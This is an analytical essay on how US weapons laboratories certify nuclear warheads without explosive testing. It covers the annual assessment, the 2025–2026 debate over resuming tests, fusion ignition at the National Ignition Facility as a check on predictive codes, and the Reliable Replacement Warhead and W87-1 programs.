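The numbers go into a review that the laboratories have completed every year since 1996, according to *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*, an article from AFSA, the American diplomats' association. For a long time QMU was only a small part of the review. In 2007 the laboratories explicitly applied it to one performance measure for each warhead, the primary's output compared with the minimum the secondary needed. A Sandia representative told the National Research Council committee that his laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". Much of the rest of the review consisted of faults that inspectors had found, tests of separate components and designers' opinions.

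The engineers and physicists responsible for a warhead first analyse its condition and present their findings. A red team, which includes people from the other laboratories and from outside, then looks for mistakes in the analysis. Miller, who went through the process as Livermore's director, writes that directors also receive an assessment from a team at the rival laboratory that has done its own calculations. Each director then has to approve a conclusion, which goes to the secretary of energy.

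The military makes its own assessment. Strategic Command, which would use the weapons in a war, has a panel that includes retired weapon designers, production managers and senior officers. The panel reviews the laboratories' analysis and advises the commander, who reports to the defense secretary. The secretaries of defense and energy then write to the president about the safety and reliability of the stockpile and say whether the country needs a nuclear test.

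The rivalry between Livermore and Los Alamos is probably the most valuable part of this system. Their designers use different codes and have different habits, so one laboratory has a fair chance of noticing a bad assumption at the other. But, as Miller says, everyone works from the same set of data. No number of reviews will find an effect that never showed up in the old tests and that neither laboratory has thought of.

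The National Research Council committee thought an outside body could check the laboratories' approach but could not independently analyze their results, because most of the necessary expertise is inside the weapons community. Strategic Command's panel partly addresses this by using retired designers, who know what to ask but trained at the laboratories whose work they are checking.

### The dispute over the assessment

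In March 1992, six months before the last American test, Miller told a House panel, "We are not ready today for significantly reduced nuclear test limits." When Scowcroft, Kissinger and Deutch wrote to the Senate in 1999, they still thought the program was too young to judge. This was hard to dispute at the time, because the annual assessment was three years old, QMU did not exist, and Livermore was only just running its first three-dimensional simulation of a primary. The objection did not rule out the program succeeding later.

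Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, argued in *The Case for Resumed Nuclear Testing* (September 2025) that stewardship is inadequate in principle, because engineers put almost nothing into service without testing the finished product. He compared the program to sending new aircraft into service without a flight test. He also called certification "a quasi-political exercise" and said that the laboratories had developed "vested interests". He claimed that even minimal testing would be cheaper and more effective, and that a year's running costs of the National Ignition Facility would pay for it.

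Schneider repeated much of this at a December 2025 symposium, whose proceedings appear in *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (Trachtenberg, 2026). He added that 33 years without tests had produced the least experienced weapon designers since the late 1940s. He also argued that a dud design does more damage as the number of warhead types falls. This second argument is sound whatever one thinks of testing, because a flaw shared by every warhead of one design disables more of the arsenal when there are four designs than when there are 20.

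The aircraft comparison is weaker. An airline can fly the same aircraft hundreds of times before it carries a passenger, but the United States never tested any nuclear weapon often enough to measure its reliability. Miller made this point in his November 2025 reply, adding that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed on their first flight. He also argued that the experts are now asking easier questions. Until late in the testing era they mainly had to predict whether new designs would work, but since then they have mostly assessed aged or refurbished copies of designs that did work.

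Franklin Miller, a retired Pentagon official (not the Livermore director), disagrees with Schneider about testing but lends some support to his charge of politics. He told the symposium that the laboratory directors had favoured allowing very small nuclear tests in 1995. By his account, the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, then threatened deep budget cuts unless they accepted a zero-yield ban, and "they caved". Franklin Miller had proposed the small tests himself, so he was on the losing side of the dispute. If he is right, the directors' assurance that Clinton cited publicly was less reliable than it appeared.

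Franklin Miller nevertheless trusts the annual assessment and says he will oppose testing until it shows a need. Pressure over a treaty also differs from a yearly technical finding that rival laboratories and a military commander must examine. A director who asked for a test would be admitting that stewardship had fallen short, but he might also win new work for his laboratory. The commander has good reason to want bad news early. These incentives do not prove that the assessment is honest. They make it hard for one person to suppress a known problem, but offer less protection against a problem that nobody recognises.

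Miller says running the National Ignition Facility costs about $400 million a year. The testing program cost $548 million in 1985, which he converts to $1.65 billion today, or about half of NNSA's present budget for research, testing and engineering. He expects a revived program would cost even more because of new regulations. These figures are a convincing argument against bringing back the old program. They apply less exactly to Schneider's proposal for a few tests, which would cost less than a year of 1980s-style testing but would still require the government to rebuild much of the testing capacity.

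Thomas Scheber, another former Pentagon official at the symposium, gave more specific evidence for testing. He said that a warhead still in the stockpile had failed a nuclear test before 1992 for reasons that remain unexplained. The laboratories changed the design and the maintenance procedures, but the moratorium prevented them from confirming the repair. In another warhead, he said, they had doubts about a movable component that selected between outputs, so they disabled it and accepted a less useful weapon. Scheber also pointed out that testing stopped too abruptly for the laboratories to plan shots to check the codes they would later depend on.

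He acknowledged that he had not seen detailed reliability data for some years, so the laboratories may have explained the failure since. An unconfirmed repair is a better reason for a test than a general wish to conduct one, because a single test under the conditions of the original failure could show whether the repair had worked. Miller holds that a test should answer a specific need. He says that in every case so far the laboratories have judged the remaining risk minimal and thought a test would not reduce it much.

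Miller's warning about overconfidence partly supports Schneider's side. He does not think a few easy successes would help, but he accepts that a large program of difficult new designs, with room for failure, could cure the overconfidence. He considers such a program unnecessary and too expensive. In effect, he agrees that designers lost a source of humility when testing ended. He instead recommends a compulsory outside review of all the evidence, including the secret part, and dates the last such review to 1999. As a former director, he has an interest in the program's reputation, which makes this recommendation more persuasive than his praise.

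### Trump's order and the geopolitical case

On 29 October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion were system tests without nuclear explosions. Trump kept suggesting otherwise. Payne (2026), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon Testing?*, quotes him complaining that Russia and China test deep underground while "we don't test".

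His officials have since made the accusation more specific. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields equal to hundreds of tons of TNT. He said China hid its activities by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

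*US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026), an AFP report, says China called the allegations "outright lies". The test ban treaty organisation said it had detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but that it can only observe explosions above about 500 tonnes. Its monitors had picked up two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no unusual activity in satellite pictures of the Chinese test site. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, insisted that the event was an explosion and said he had seen other information besides the seismic signal. There is not enough public evidence to settle the dispute.

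On 24 March DiNanno told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration had not decided what any testing program would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground nuclear explosions and said Russian and Chinese testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

Wright told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 13 May that the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable, but that the president might want a nuclear test for "other reasons". Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, supported him and said that the decision was also geopolitical and political. These quotations come from *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, published by TASS, the Russian state news agency. Russia has an interest in whether the United States tests, but the quotations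 are consistent with earlier assessments.

The officials considering a test therefore do not claim that the existing warheads need one. In *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, Schneider (2026) bases the case for testing on what rivals may be learning. He cites a 1995 JASON finding that tests of up to 500 tons would let designers study the ignition of the boost gas, a critical step in a primary. He argues that China could use such tests to develop smaller warheads and put several on one missile.

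The size of the tests matters a great deal. Schneider quotes the former Livermore director John Foster, who thought that even tests below one ton could provide high confidence in how weapons perform at low yield. Miller considers hydronuclear tests far too expensive for the data they produce, and rates well-instrumented subcritical experiments more highly. An American program "on an equal basis" could be nearly worthless or quite informative, depending on what Russia and China are actually doing.

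Payne accepts that the annual assessment may be entirely right about the existing stockpile, but says it leaves out what weapons the country will need in future. If deterring Russia, China and North Korea together requires new kinds of warhead, officials would have to ask whether those warheads need tests, and Payne does not claim to know the answer. His argument does not depend on secret foreign tests. Wright's technical point does not answer it either, because certifying an old design does not show whether a new one would work.

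Opponents reply that resumed testing would help other countries more. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, notes that China has conducted less than one-twentieth as many nuclear tests as the United States and could use new ones to develop lighter warheads. The Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia would respond in kind. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, agrees that the United States could learn important things from tests but thinks it would lose more than it gained. Supporters answer that Russia and China are already testing, so American restraint achieves little. Even if they are, openly ending the moratorium could let them conduct much larger and better-instrumented explosions than they can hide.

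Franklin Miller accepts that both countries conduct tiny secret tests but sees no reason to copy them. He thinks the United States should build and test according to its own needs, and he would rather spend the money on new delivery systems. The Arms Control Association proposes that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold technical talks to agree on how to check for very small explosions at the old test sites.

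No test could follow quickly in any case, as the Biden administration aimed only to be able to conduct one within 36 months of a decision. The legal ban on testing lapsed long ago, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing* proposes that Congress require a formal finding of technical need before any test. Based on Wright's testimony, the president could not have obtained that finding in May 2026.

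On 30 September 2026, eleven months after Trump's order, the NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the country's ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the explosion to the kind of hidden test that Washington accuses China of conducting. Better detection would help settle whether the other powers are testing, which is the main factual question in the geopolitical case.

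## Fusion ignition as a test of prediction

American weapons laboratories have not been able to check a prediction of a complete nuclear explosion since 1992, but they can check predictions about laser fusion at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in Livermore. The codes used for these predictions contain much of the same physics as weapons codes. Simulations with the fusion codes suggested that NIF could ignite a capsule of fusion fuel, which nobody had done in a laboratory. NIF fired its first fusion shots in 2010 and achieved ignition in December 2022. Much of this work is public, and it provides the best open record of how well the laboratories can predict something new.

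### What ignition means

NIF fires 192 laser beams into a hohlraum, a gold-lined cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser. The beams heat the inside wall until it gives off X-rays, which strike a capsule about two millimetres across. The capsule has a shell of plastic or diamond around a frozen layer of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The X-rays heat the outside of the shell so quickly that it flies off, and the recoil drives the rest of the shell inwards.

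If the implosion is fast and even enough, a hot spot forms in the middle and nuclei there start to fuse. Fusion releases neutrons, most of which escape, and helium nuclei, which heat the fuel around them. That heat can start more fusion if it builds up before the fuel cools or flies apart.

Researchers define ignition in two ways. Under the Lawson criterion, the fuel has to heat itself faster than it loses energy. In 1997 the National Academy of Sciences used a simpler definition, in which the fusion energy has to exceed the laser energy delivered to the target. The ratio of the two is the target gain, so ignition requires a gain above 1. (This leaves out the much larger amount of energy needed to run the laser.)

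A shot in August 2021 met the first definition but not the second, with a gain of 0.7 (Abu-Shawareb, Acree and colleagues, 2022, *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*). Livermore's forecasts for the 2022 shot used the academy's definition.

### Forecasts before the first shots

Physicists published the idea of laser-driven ignition in 1972, and Livermore built larger and larger lasers to pursue it. Shiva delivered 10 kilojoules in 1977 and Nova 120 kilojoules in 1984. By 2012 NIF could deliver 1.85 megajoules (MJ), about 15 times as much as Nova. Nova could not test a capsule at that energy, so designers had to rely heavily on their codes to predict how one would behave. According to Reis and colleagues, the best codes available when NIF was planned suggested that ignition was feasible on a laboratory scale.

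The academy agreed in 1997 that "the achievement of ignition appears likely". Miller, who once managed the construction of NIF, says the academy's experts privately put the odds at 50/50. He heard this from the physicist John Lindl, so the evidence is second-hand. If it is true, the public forecast was more confident than the experts were.

Neither version, as Miller gives it, gives a date for ignition, which makes both hard to score. "Likely" would have looked wrong in 2012 and right in 2023, and a forecast of ignition without a deadline can hardly be proved wrong while the laser keeps running.

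### The first campaign, 2010 to 2012

The early shots fell far short of ignition. Clark and colleagues later reconstructed one of them, from 21 March 2012, in detailed simulations. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces some of the results. Each fusion reaction releases one neutron, so the number of neutrons measures how much fusion took place.

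| Case | Neutrons, in trillions | Compared with a flawless implosion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a flawless implosion | 33,000 | – |
| Simulation with uneven X-rays only | 3,900 | 8 times lower |
| Simulation with the capsule's support membrane only | 2,200 | 15 times lower |
| Two-dimensional simulation with all the flaws | 1,100 | 30 times lower |
| Three-dimensional simulation with all the flaws | 600 | 55 times lower |
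| Measurement | 420 | 79 times lower |

The measured result corresponds to about 1,200 joules, less than a thousandth of the energy the laser could deliver. Even without any flaws, this shot would have released less than 0.1 MJ, so it would not have ignited.

The biggest single cause of the loss was the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place. Reis and colleagues put its thickness at only 110 nanometres, about one ten-thousandth of the capsule's radius. In the simulation, it pushed fingers of cold fuel deep into the hot spot. Uneven X-rays squashed the hot spot out of shape, and roughness on the capsule's surface would have cut the yield by a factor of five on its own. Designers had expected flaws in the capsules, but Reis and colleagues write that the flaws distorted the implosions much more than anyone had first appreciated.

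The effects also interacted. If each flaw had reduced the yield independently, together they would have reduced it by a factor of about 8 × 15 × 5, or 600. In the two-dimensional simulation, they reduced it by a factor of 30. A team that measured each flaw separately and multiplied the results would therefore have been too pessimistic this time, by a factor of 20.

Better computing helped with the diagnosis. The three-dimensional simulation accounted for nearly a factor of two that the two-dimensional one had missed, and came within about 43% of the measurement. But the researchers ran it after the shot, when they already knew the measured result.

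The ranking of the flaws did not carry over to the next design either. The membrane had been the main problem in the first shot, but in simulations of a September 2013 shot with a differently shaped laser pulse, it reduced the yield by only a factor of five, while uneven X-rays alone reduced it by a factor of 20.

### Ten years of corrections

The 2013 design strengthened the early part of the laser pulse, which made the implosion more stable. The helium nuclei began to heat the fuel noticeably, but the yield was still far too low. Livermore then switched from plastic capsules to diamond and put less gas in the hohlraum, so that the gas interfered less with the laser beams. Diamond also allowed a shorter pulse, which made the implosion easier to keep round.

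Next, the designers made the capsule larger relative to the hohlraum, so that it absorbed more of the energy. In late 2020 this led to a burning plasma, in which fusion is the main source of heat in the fuel. After more changes to the hohlraum and capsule, a shot in August 2021 released 1.35 MJ of fusion energy from about 1.9 MJ of laser light.

Livermore repeated the experiment with the same design, but none of the repeats matched that result. The capsules and the delivery of the laser energy differed slightly from shot to shot, and Kustowski and colleagues say the repeats showed that the design was extremely sensitive to such differences.

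For the next campaign, engineers raised the laser energy to 2.05 MJ. The designer Annie Kritcher had found in simulations with the code HYDRA that a thicker shell would produce a better hot spot and keep more of the shell material out of the fuel. The first shot with this design, in September 2022, released more than 1 MJ. A shot on 5 December produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser energy, a gain of 1.5.

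The number of experiments it took to reach ignition depends on which ones are counted. *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning*, a 2019 conference abstract, refers to hundreds of ignition experiments, none of which had succeeded. Kustowski and colleagues say there were about ten full-scale shots with deuterium and tritium a year, which would make roughly 120 between 2010 and 2022. Even the lower figure is 20 times the number of nuclear tests that a new American warhead typically needed. Subcritical experiments now take place about once a year, so 120 of them would take more than a century.

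### Yields since 2022

| Date | Fusion energy | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.2 MJ | A record at the time |
| April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | Retest of a design that had first given 5 MJ |
| June 2025 | 2.4 MJ | Los Alamos design with windows in the hohlraum |
| October 2025 | 3.6 MJ | Exposure of plutonium samples to neutrons |

The April 2025 shot is still the record, with a gain of 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says the yield rose from 5 to 8.6 MJ because the target was better made and the laser energy was better delivered. So one attempt yielded 72% more than another at the same design, even after 15 years of practice.

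The record design also shows what simulation can do well. Capsules contain a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. In earlier capsules, the tungsten layer had sharp edges. Simulations showed that these edges could make the shell mix with the fuel, so Livermore made the tungsten concentration rise and fall gradually. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) that two shots with the new layer gave up to 2.2 times the yield of the closest comparable shot with the old one.

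The simulations were probably right that the new layer would increase the yield, but two shots are too few to show by how much. If they were the 5 MJ and 8.6 MJ shots, the layer increased the yield by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.2, and part of the higher figure was due to luck with the target and the laser.

Los Alamos tried a riskier change in June 2025. Its designers cut windows into the hohlraum wall to let out X-rays from the burning fuel, so that experimenters could use the X-rays to test other materials. According to a Hungarian news report, Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026), Brian Haines, one of the designers, said that the smallest loss of energy or disturbance could prevent ignition. Haines had helped develop xRAGE, the laboratory's code for modeling hohlraums and capsules. The shot ignited,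 a modest success for designers who were changing another laboratory's target.

NIF had achieved ignition ten times by 1 October 2025, according to OKDiario's *California fires the world's largest energy laser at a target*. At about ten full-scale shots a year, that would be roughly one shot in three since the first success. This rate is only a rough guide to reliability, because some of the shots that didn't ignite may have been fired for other purposes.

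### The forecast for December 2022

Livermore made its most careful forecast with machine learning. *Predicting performance variability of National Ignition Facility experiments* describes the problem that led to the method. Researchers can often use simulation codes to explain a shot after adjusting uncertain inputs, such as the unevenness of the X-rays, to match the measurements. But to predict the next shot, they have to know in advance what will go wrong.

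Kustowski and colleagues describe how the team estimated this:

1. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight inputs that represented flaws in the implosion, and trained a neural network to imitate the results.
2. They used the network to find which combinations of flaws could explain the measurements from the August 2021 shot and its repeats. This took about a million evaluations, far too many for the full code.
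3. They combined the answers into a statistical description of how much the flaws varied between shots.
4. They ran a few dozen simulations of the new design and retrained the network to represent it. They had as little as two weeks for this.
5. They applied the same range of flaws to the new design and counted how often it ignited.

An example with invented numbers shows why the old shots were essential. Suppose a capsule ignites if it receives at least 100 units of useful energy. Without flaws, the old design would receive 105 units and the new one 114, so a code that ignores flaws predicts that both will ignite. But four past shots suggest that flaws take away 4%, 10%, 14% or 20% of the energy.

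| Loss | Old design receives | New design receives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 100.8, ignites | 109.4, ignites |
| 10% | 94.5, fails | 102.6, ignites |
| 14% | 90.3, fails | 98.0, fails |
| 20% | 84.0, fails | 91.2, fails |

The old design ignites in one case out of four and the new design in two, so a forecaster would give them chances of 25% and 50%. The 105 and the 114 come from the simulation, but only experiments can determine the losses.

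Kelli Humbird, one of the researchers, described the result in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* as "a distribution of things that go wrong". The method assumes that the new design will have the same flaws as the old one. That was reasonable when the changes were a slightly thicker capsule and 8% more laser energy. It would have been much less safe between 2012 and 2013, when the main cause of the losses changed.

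### Fifty percent or seventy

The team gave its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* puts the chance of ignition at 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the August 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues later put the two chances at 48% and 7%. A week after the shot, the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, said the predictions had indicated a "better than 50% chance", according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

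*Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Science*, gives a higher number. Its abstract states that the model predicted ignition before the experiment with a probability above 70%, and Gizmodo gives the exact figure as 74%. Humbird told Gizmodo that later changes to the physics in the model had moved the figure from 50% to 70%, which largely explains the conflict between the two sets of numbers.

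The real forecast was therefore about 50%. The changes may well have improved the model, but the people who made them already knew that the shot had ignited, so the 74% was not a prediction.

A single success is weak evidence for either number. If a sceptic had given the shot a 10% chance, ignition would have been five times as likely under the team's forecast as under the sceptic's. That favours the team but would not convince a determined sceptic. The yield forecast was more informative. The team expected two to three times the energy of the 2021 record, and the shot released 2.3 times as much. Humbird cautioned at the time that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model".

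Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same design also agreed with the predictions. In November 2023 they presented forecasts for three untried designs, with chances of ignition from 74% to 93%. These forecasts are better tests than the revised 74%, because the team committed to them before the experiments.

A harder test may come if Livermore raises the maximum laser energy to 2.6 MJ, as it wants to. It says that yields above 30 MJ would then be possible, more than three times the record, with 25% more laser energy than the record shot used. The laser is currently limited to 1.9 MJ, below its old maximum, while engineers repair damaged equipment.

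Designers may soon have far more target designs than they can test. Livermore has demonstrated a language model that took a hand-drawn sketch of a capsule and a written request, set up and ran thousands of simulations, and produced a new target design. This could save designers a lot of time, but NIF would still have to fire a shot to find out whether the capsule worked.

### Vindication or warning

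Miller thinks ignition vindicates stewardship. He argues that both efforts had to combine simulation, precise measurement and materials science to solve complicated problems, so success at ignition gives confidence in stewardship. He also values NIF as a place where designers learn to question their assumptions.

The codes' basic claim, that a laser of about NIF's size could ignite a capsule, held up. Ignition took only 11% more energy than NIF could deliver in 2012, so the early failures did not mean that the codes were worthless. Simulations also pointed designers towards the thicker shell and the gradual tungsten layer.

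In 2010 the experts had the codes, the computers and decades of experience, but they did not foresee how badly small flaws would spoil the implosions. They found out by firing the complete system and measuring what happened. Over the next 12 years they repeatedly changed the design and fired again. American warhead designers worked in much the same way until the testing moratorium. Ignition is therefore strong evidence that simulation works when combined with repeated tests of the whole device, but much weaker evidence that it works without such tests.

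The most important limit of the comparison with warheads is that a capsule has very little margin, which makes NIF's failures look worse than they should. Katz calls fusion capsules a well-known example of a steep cliff in performance, and says that designers who work near a cliff need extensive experience from experiments. NIF's designers could not move far from the cliff because the laser's energy was limited. Warhead designers have usually had more freedom to add margin, so an error that stops a capsule from igniting might make no practical difference to a warhead.

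Size also matters. A membrane 110 nanometres thick is a serious flaw on a capsule with a radius of one millimetre, but it would be 100 times smaller in proportion to an object 100 times larger. The warheads in the stockpile also have a record of successful nuclear tests, while NIF's designers in 2010 had never seen a laser achieve fusion ignition.

Success is also easier for NIF than for a warhead, because a fusion experiment does not have to be reliable. A 50% chance of ignition easily justified firing the laser, and a failure would have given the team more data for the next attempt. The most confident of the 2023 forecasts, at 93%, is still well below the 100% certainty that the laboratories have historically claimed for a warhead's nuclear package.

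## New warhead designs without an explosive test

The warheads that American laboratories certify each year are old designs that were tested in nuclear explosions. The United States plans to replace some of them with warheads it will not test that way. Britain plans to do the same, and France already has such warheads in service. All three governments call this safe, but the old tests support some kinds of "new" warhead much better than others.

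### Four meanings of "new"

American life extension programs have mostly produced refurbished warheads, which are old warheads with some parts replaced. Miller writes that they are no more "new" than a refurbished Chevrolet from the 1980s.

Designers can also build a new warhead from tested parts, for example by joining the primary of one tested device to the secondary of another. Each part has been tested, but the combination may not have been. In 2012 the National Research Council judged that stewardship had advanced enough for the laboratories to consider reusing or replacing nuclear components, as well as refurbishing them.

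A new design inside the tested range has never been exploded, but it resembles tested devices closely enough for their data to apply. Miller says the American program is only now beginning to consider such designs. They would match existing warheads in size, weight and yield but differ in some details.

A new concept works in a way that the old tests did not cover. One example is an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which American scientists worked on in the 1980s. The first secondary for the B77 bomb was a more modest new concept, and its performance in a 1974 test disappointed its designers.

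| What is "new" | What the old tests cover | Does stewardship claim to cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A refurbished warhead | The whole design, apart from the changes | Yes |
| A new warhead from tested parts | The parts, but perhaps not together | Yes, with enough margin |
| A new design within the tested range | Similar devices | Increasingly, with enough margin |
| A new concept | Little or nothing | No |

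Miller accepts changes to a warhead if they are "well grounded in the past nuclear test data base" and the design has sufficient margin. Both are needed. The W80 had passed nuclear tests before it failed in the cold, where its margin was too small. A new concept might appear to have a huge margin, but without relevant tests its designers would have little idea how wrong that estimate could be.

The laboratories' claims have widened over time. In 1993, planners assumed that the stockpile would contain no new designs. By 2012 the National Research Council was willing to consider replacing nuclear components, and by 2025 Miller was writing about new designs within a "well-tested" space. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so nobody has checked the wider claims against one, though better codes and experiments may justify them.

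### Where the tested range ends

It can be hard to say whether a design lies within the tested range. Suppose engineers have tested a small device in the cold and a large one in the heat, and now want to rely on a small device in the heat. They have tested that size and that temperature, but not together. Whether the old data applies depends on whether size changes the effect of heat.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. A design with ten features, each of which can take three values, has

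3¹⁰ = 59,049

possible versions, more than 50 times the number of nuclear tests the United States has conducted. Designers do not need to test them all, because many features hardly affect one another. But they need a theory or a code to tell them which ones do. A judgment that a design is "within the tested range" therefore already relies partly on simulation.

American designers deliberately explored some of these limits. Miller writes that from the late 1960s they tested variations in materials and engineering tolerances to learn how large those variations could be. The results are directly useful for refurbishment, which introduces similar variations, but less useful for a design that changes several important features at once.

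### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The fullest public argument about building a warhead without testing it concerned the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a program Congress started in 2004. O'Brien, Fearey and colleagues (2005) made the case for the program in *Sustaining The Nuclear Enterprise*, which senior weapons managers at all three laboratories endorsed.

O'Brien and colleagues agreed that stewardship was working and could continue to work, but they criticized the warheads themselves. Designers in the 1970s and 1980s had wanted as much yield as possible for a given weight. They could accept small margins because a nuclear test would confirm that the weapon worked. They also expected each warhead to serve for only a decade or two, and they had a large factory system that could handle hazardous materials and very exact tolerances. By 2005 the factories could no longer reproduce some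 of the old materials and processes, yet the government planned to keep the warheads until about 2040.

O'Brien and colleagues worried that small changes would build up over repeated refurbishments and make certification less certain. They also thought refurbishment gave designers too little practice, so the laboratories might no longer have people who knew how to do a fundamental redesign if a fault required one.

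They proposed designing warheads that would be easier to certify. These would have larger margins, work more simply, use well-understood technology and include features that engineers could check without a nuclear explosion. They would also be easier to make and harder for a thief to use. If factories could respond quickly to a problem, the country could keep fewer warheads in reserve. O'Brien and colleagues "anticipated" that the laboratories could certify such warheads without nuclear testing if the margins were large enough compared with the uncertainties.

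A larger margin helps only if uncertainty grows by a smaller proportion. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that an old warhead has a margin of 20 and an uncertainty of 8, a ratio of 2.5, and that its replacement has a margin of 40. If the replacement's uncertainty is 10, the ratio rises to 4 and the replacement is the safer choice. If its uncertainty is 16, the ratio is still 2.5 and the country has gained nothing. If it is 25, the ratio falls to 1.6. Designers can calculate the extra margin fairly easily, but the extra uncertainty depends on what they may have missed, and they would have no nuclear test to reveal it.

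When congressional appropriators funded the program for 2006, they tried to reduce this risk by requiring any new design to stay within limits that past nuclear tests had validated.

Livermore and Los Alamos competed for the work, and on 2 March 2007 NNSA chose Livermore's design. According to the American Physical Society, Livermore's design was more cautious and previously tested, while the Los Alamos design was more creative but untested. Both laboratories claimed they could certify a warhead without testing it, but the government still preferred the design with a test record.

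Thomas D'Agostino, who ran NNSA's defense programs, saw only a very small likelihood that the warhead would need a test, and he told reporters why. According to the summary in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How to Test a (New) Nuclear Bomb*, he said the primary had already passed a test in the desert, the secondary belonged to a tested family, and the warhead had more margin than it needed.

D'Agostino's case was strongest for the primary. The public cannot tell whether a secondary "in the same family" as tested ones is nearly identical to them or differs in ways that matter. He relied first on past explosive tests, second on margin, and on calculation to connect the two. He did not claim that computers can certify any design.

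### The reviews of 2007

The American Association for the Advancement of Science published the first major outside review, *The United States Nuclear Weapons Program*, in April 2007. Bruce Tarter, a former director of Livermore, chaired the panel. Its other members included former laboratory directors and security officials, according to Physics Today's *weapons experts and congress slow warhead program*.

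DefenceTalk reported that the panel concluded most of the benefits would come only in the long term, after the government had modernised its factories. The panel saw risks in every option, including keeping the old warheads. But it thought the early stages of the program could be a "prudent hedge", according to Energy Daily's *Replacement Warhead Program Poses Challenges For Weapons Complex* (2007). NNSA (2007) welcomed the study as consistent with its own plans. Hedging is a good reason to pay for design studies, but calling the program a hedge does not establish that the finished warhead would work.

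JASON looked more closely at certification and concluded in an unclassified summary, dated 29 August 2007, that "certification is not yet assured", the Arms Control Association reported. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work*, the reviewers wanted NNSA to resolve uncertainties in manufacturing the warhead and predicting its performance.

Arms Control Wonk's *JASON Questions RRW* (2007) quotes more of the summary, in which the reviewers asked for new experiments, better computational tools, and a better scientific understanding of how the results would connect to the old nuclear tests. The last was the hardest to provide, because no permitted experiment includes a complete explosion.

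The JASON finding is especially informative because the design was so conservative. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, the reviewers reported that designers had fully tested its nuclear components before the moratorium. They still did not think the laboratories were ready to certify the whole warhead. The laboratories had yet to show that the parts would work together after the changes.

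The reviewers did not call certification impossible, and the Federation thought that designers could in principle certify a warhead without testing it. NNSA replied that it would take the recommendations into account in its certification plan and promised wider peer review. But the dispute ended before anyone found out whether these steps would have satisfied JASON.

Congress gave NNSA no money for the warhead in fiscal year 2008, and in 2009 the Obama administration called for work on it to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2009) sets out the case against it. Critics thought refurbishment could maintain the stockpile indefinitely, doubted that the new warheads would save money, and saw no military need for them. They also worried that untested warheads would make a return to testing more likely. The laboratories could check a doubt about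 an old warhead against its test record, but a future president might have no way to settle a doubt about a new one except by testing it.

The physicist Sidney Drell and the former ambassador James Goodby found it hard to imagine that untested designs could be more reliable than an arsenal based on more than 1,000 tests. Their objection is strong against a wholly new design but weaker against one whose primary had already worked in an explosive test, since some of those tests were of that primary and devices like it.

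The laboratories' worry about accumulating changes also looked less urgent by 2009. JASON reviewed the life extension programs that year and found "no evidence" that changes from ageing and refurbishment had made certification riskier, according to Arms Control Wonk's *JASON LEP Study* (2009). This finding removed the main technical reason for hurrying, though it does not refute O'Brien and colleagues, who were looking ahead to 2040.

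The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* (2007) describes people who shared the laboratories' worry that refurbishment would gradually weaken the link to the tested designs, but who thought only new nuclear tests could maintain confidence. On this view, a replacement warhead would not solve the problem, because it would give up part of the same link all at once.

The program ended before anyone certified the warhead, built it for the stockpile or exploded it, so it left open whether the design would have worked. The program is evidence of how carefully reviewers treated even a modest departure from the old tests.

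### The W87-1 and the W93

Many of the Reliable Replacement Warhead's aims have since returned under other names. Miller writes that the United States is just beginning to introduce designs that do the same military job as the old ones but are more robust and easier to make and maintain. O'Brien and colleagues asked for much the same thing 20 years earlier.

The W87-1 will replace the W78 warhead and sit on the Air Force's new Sentinel missile. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship*, a December 2024 summary, calls it the first warhead since the end of testing whose components will all be newly made. Earlier programs reused many old components. The laboratory says the W87-1 is based on a tested nuclear design and will not need a nuclear test.

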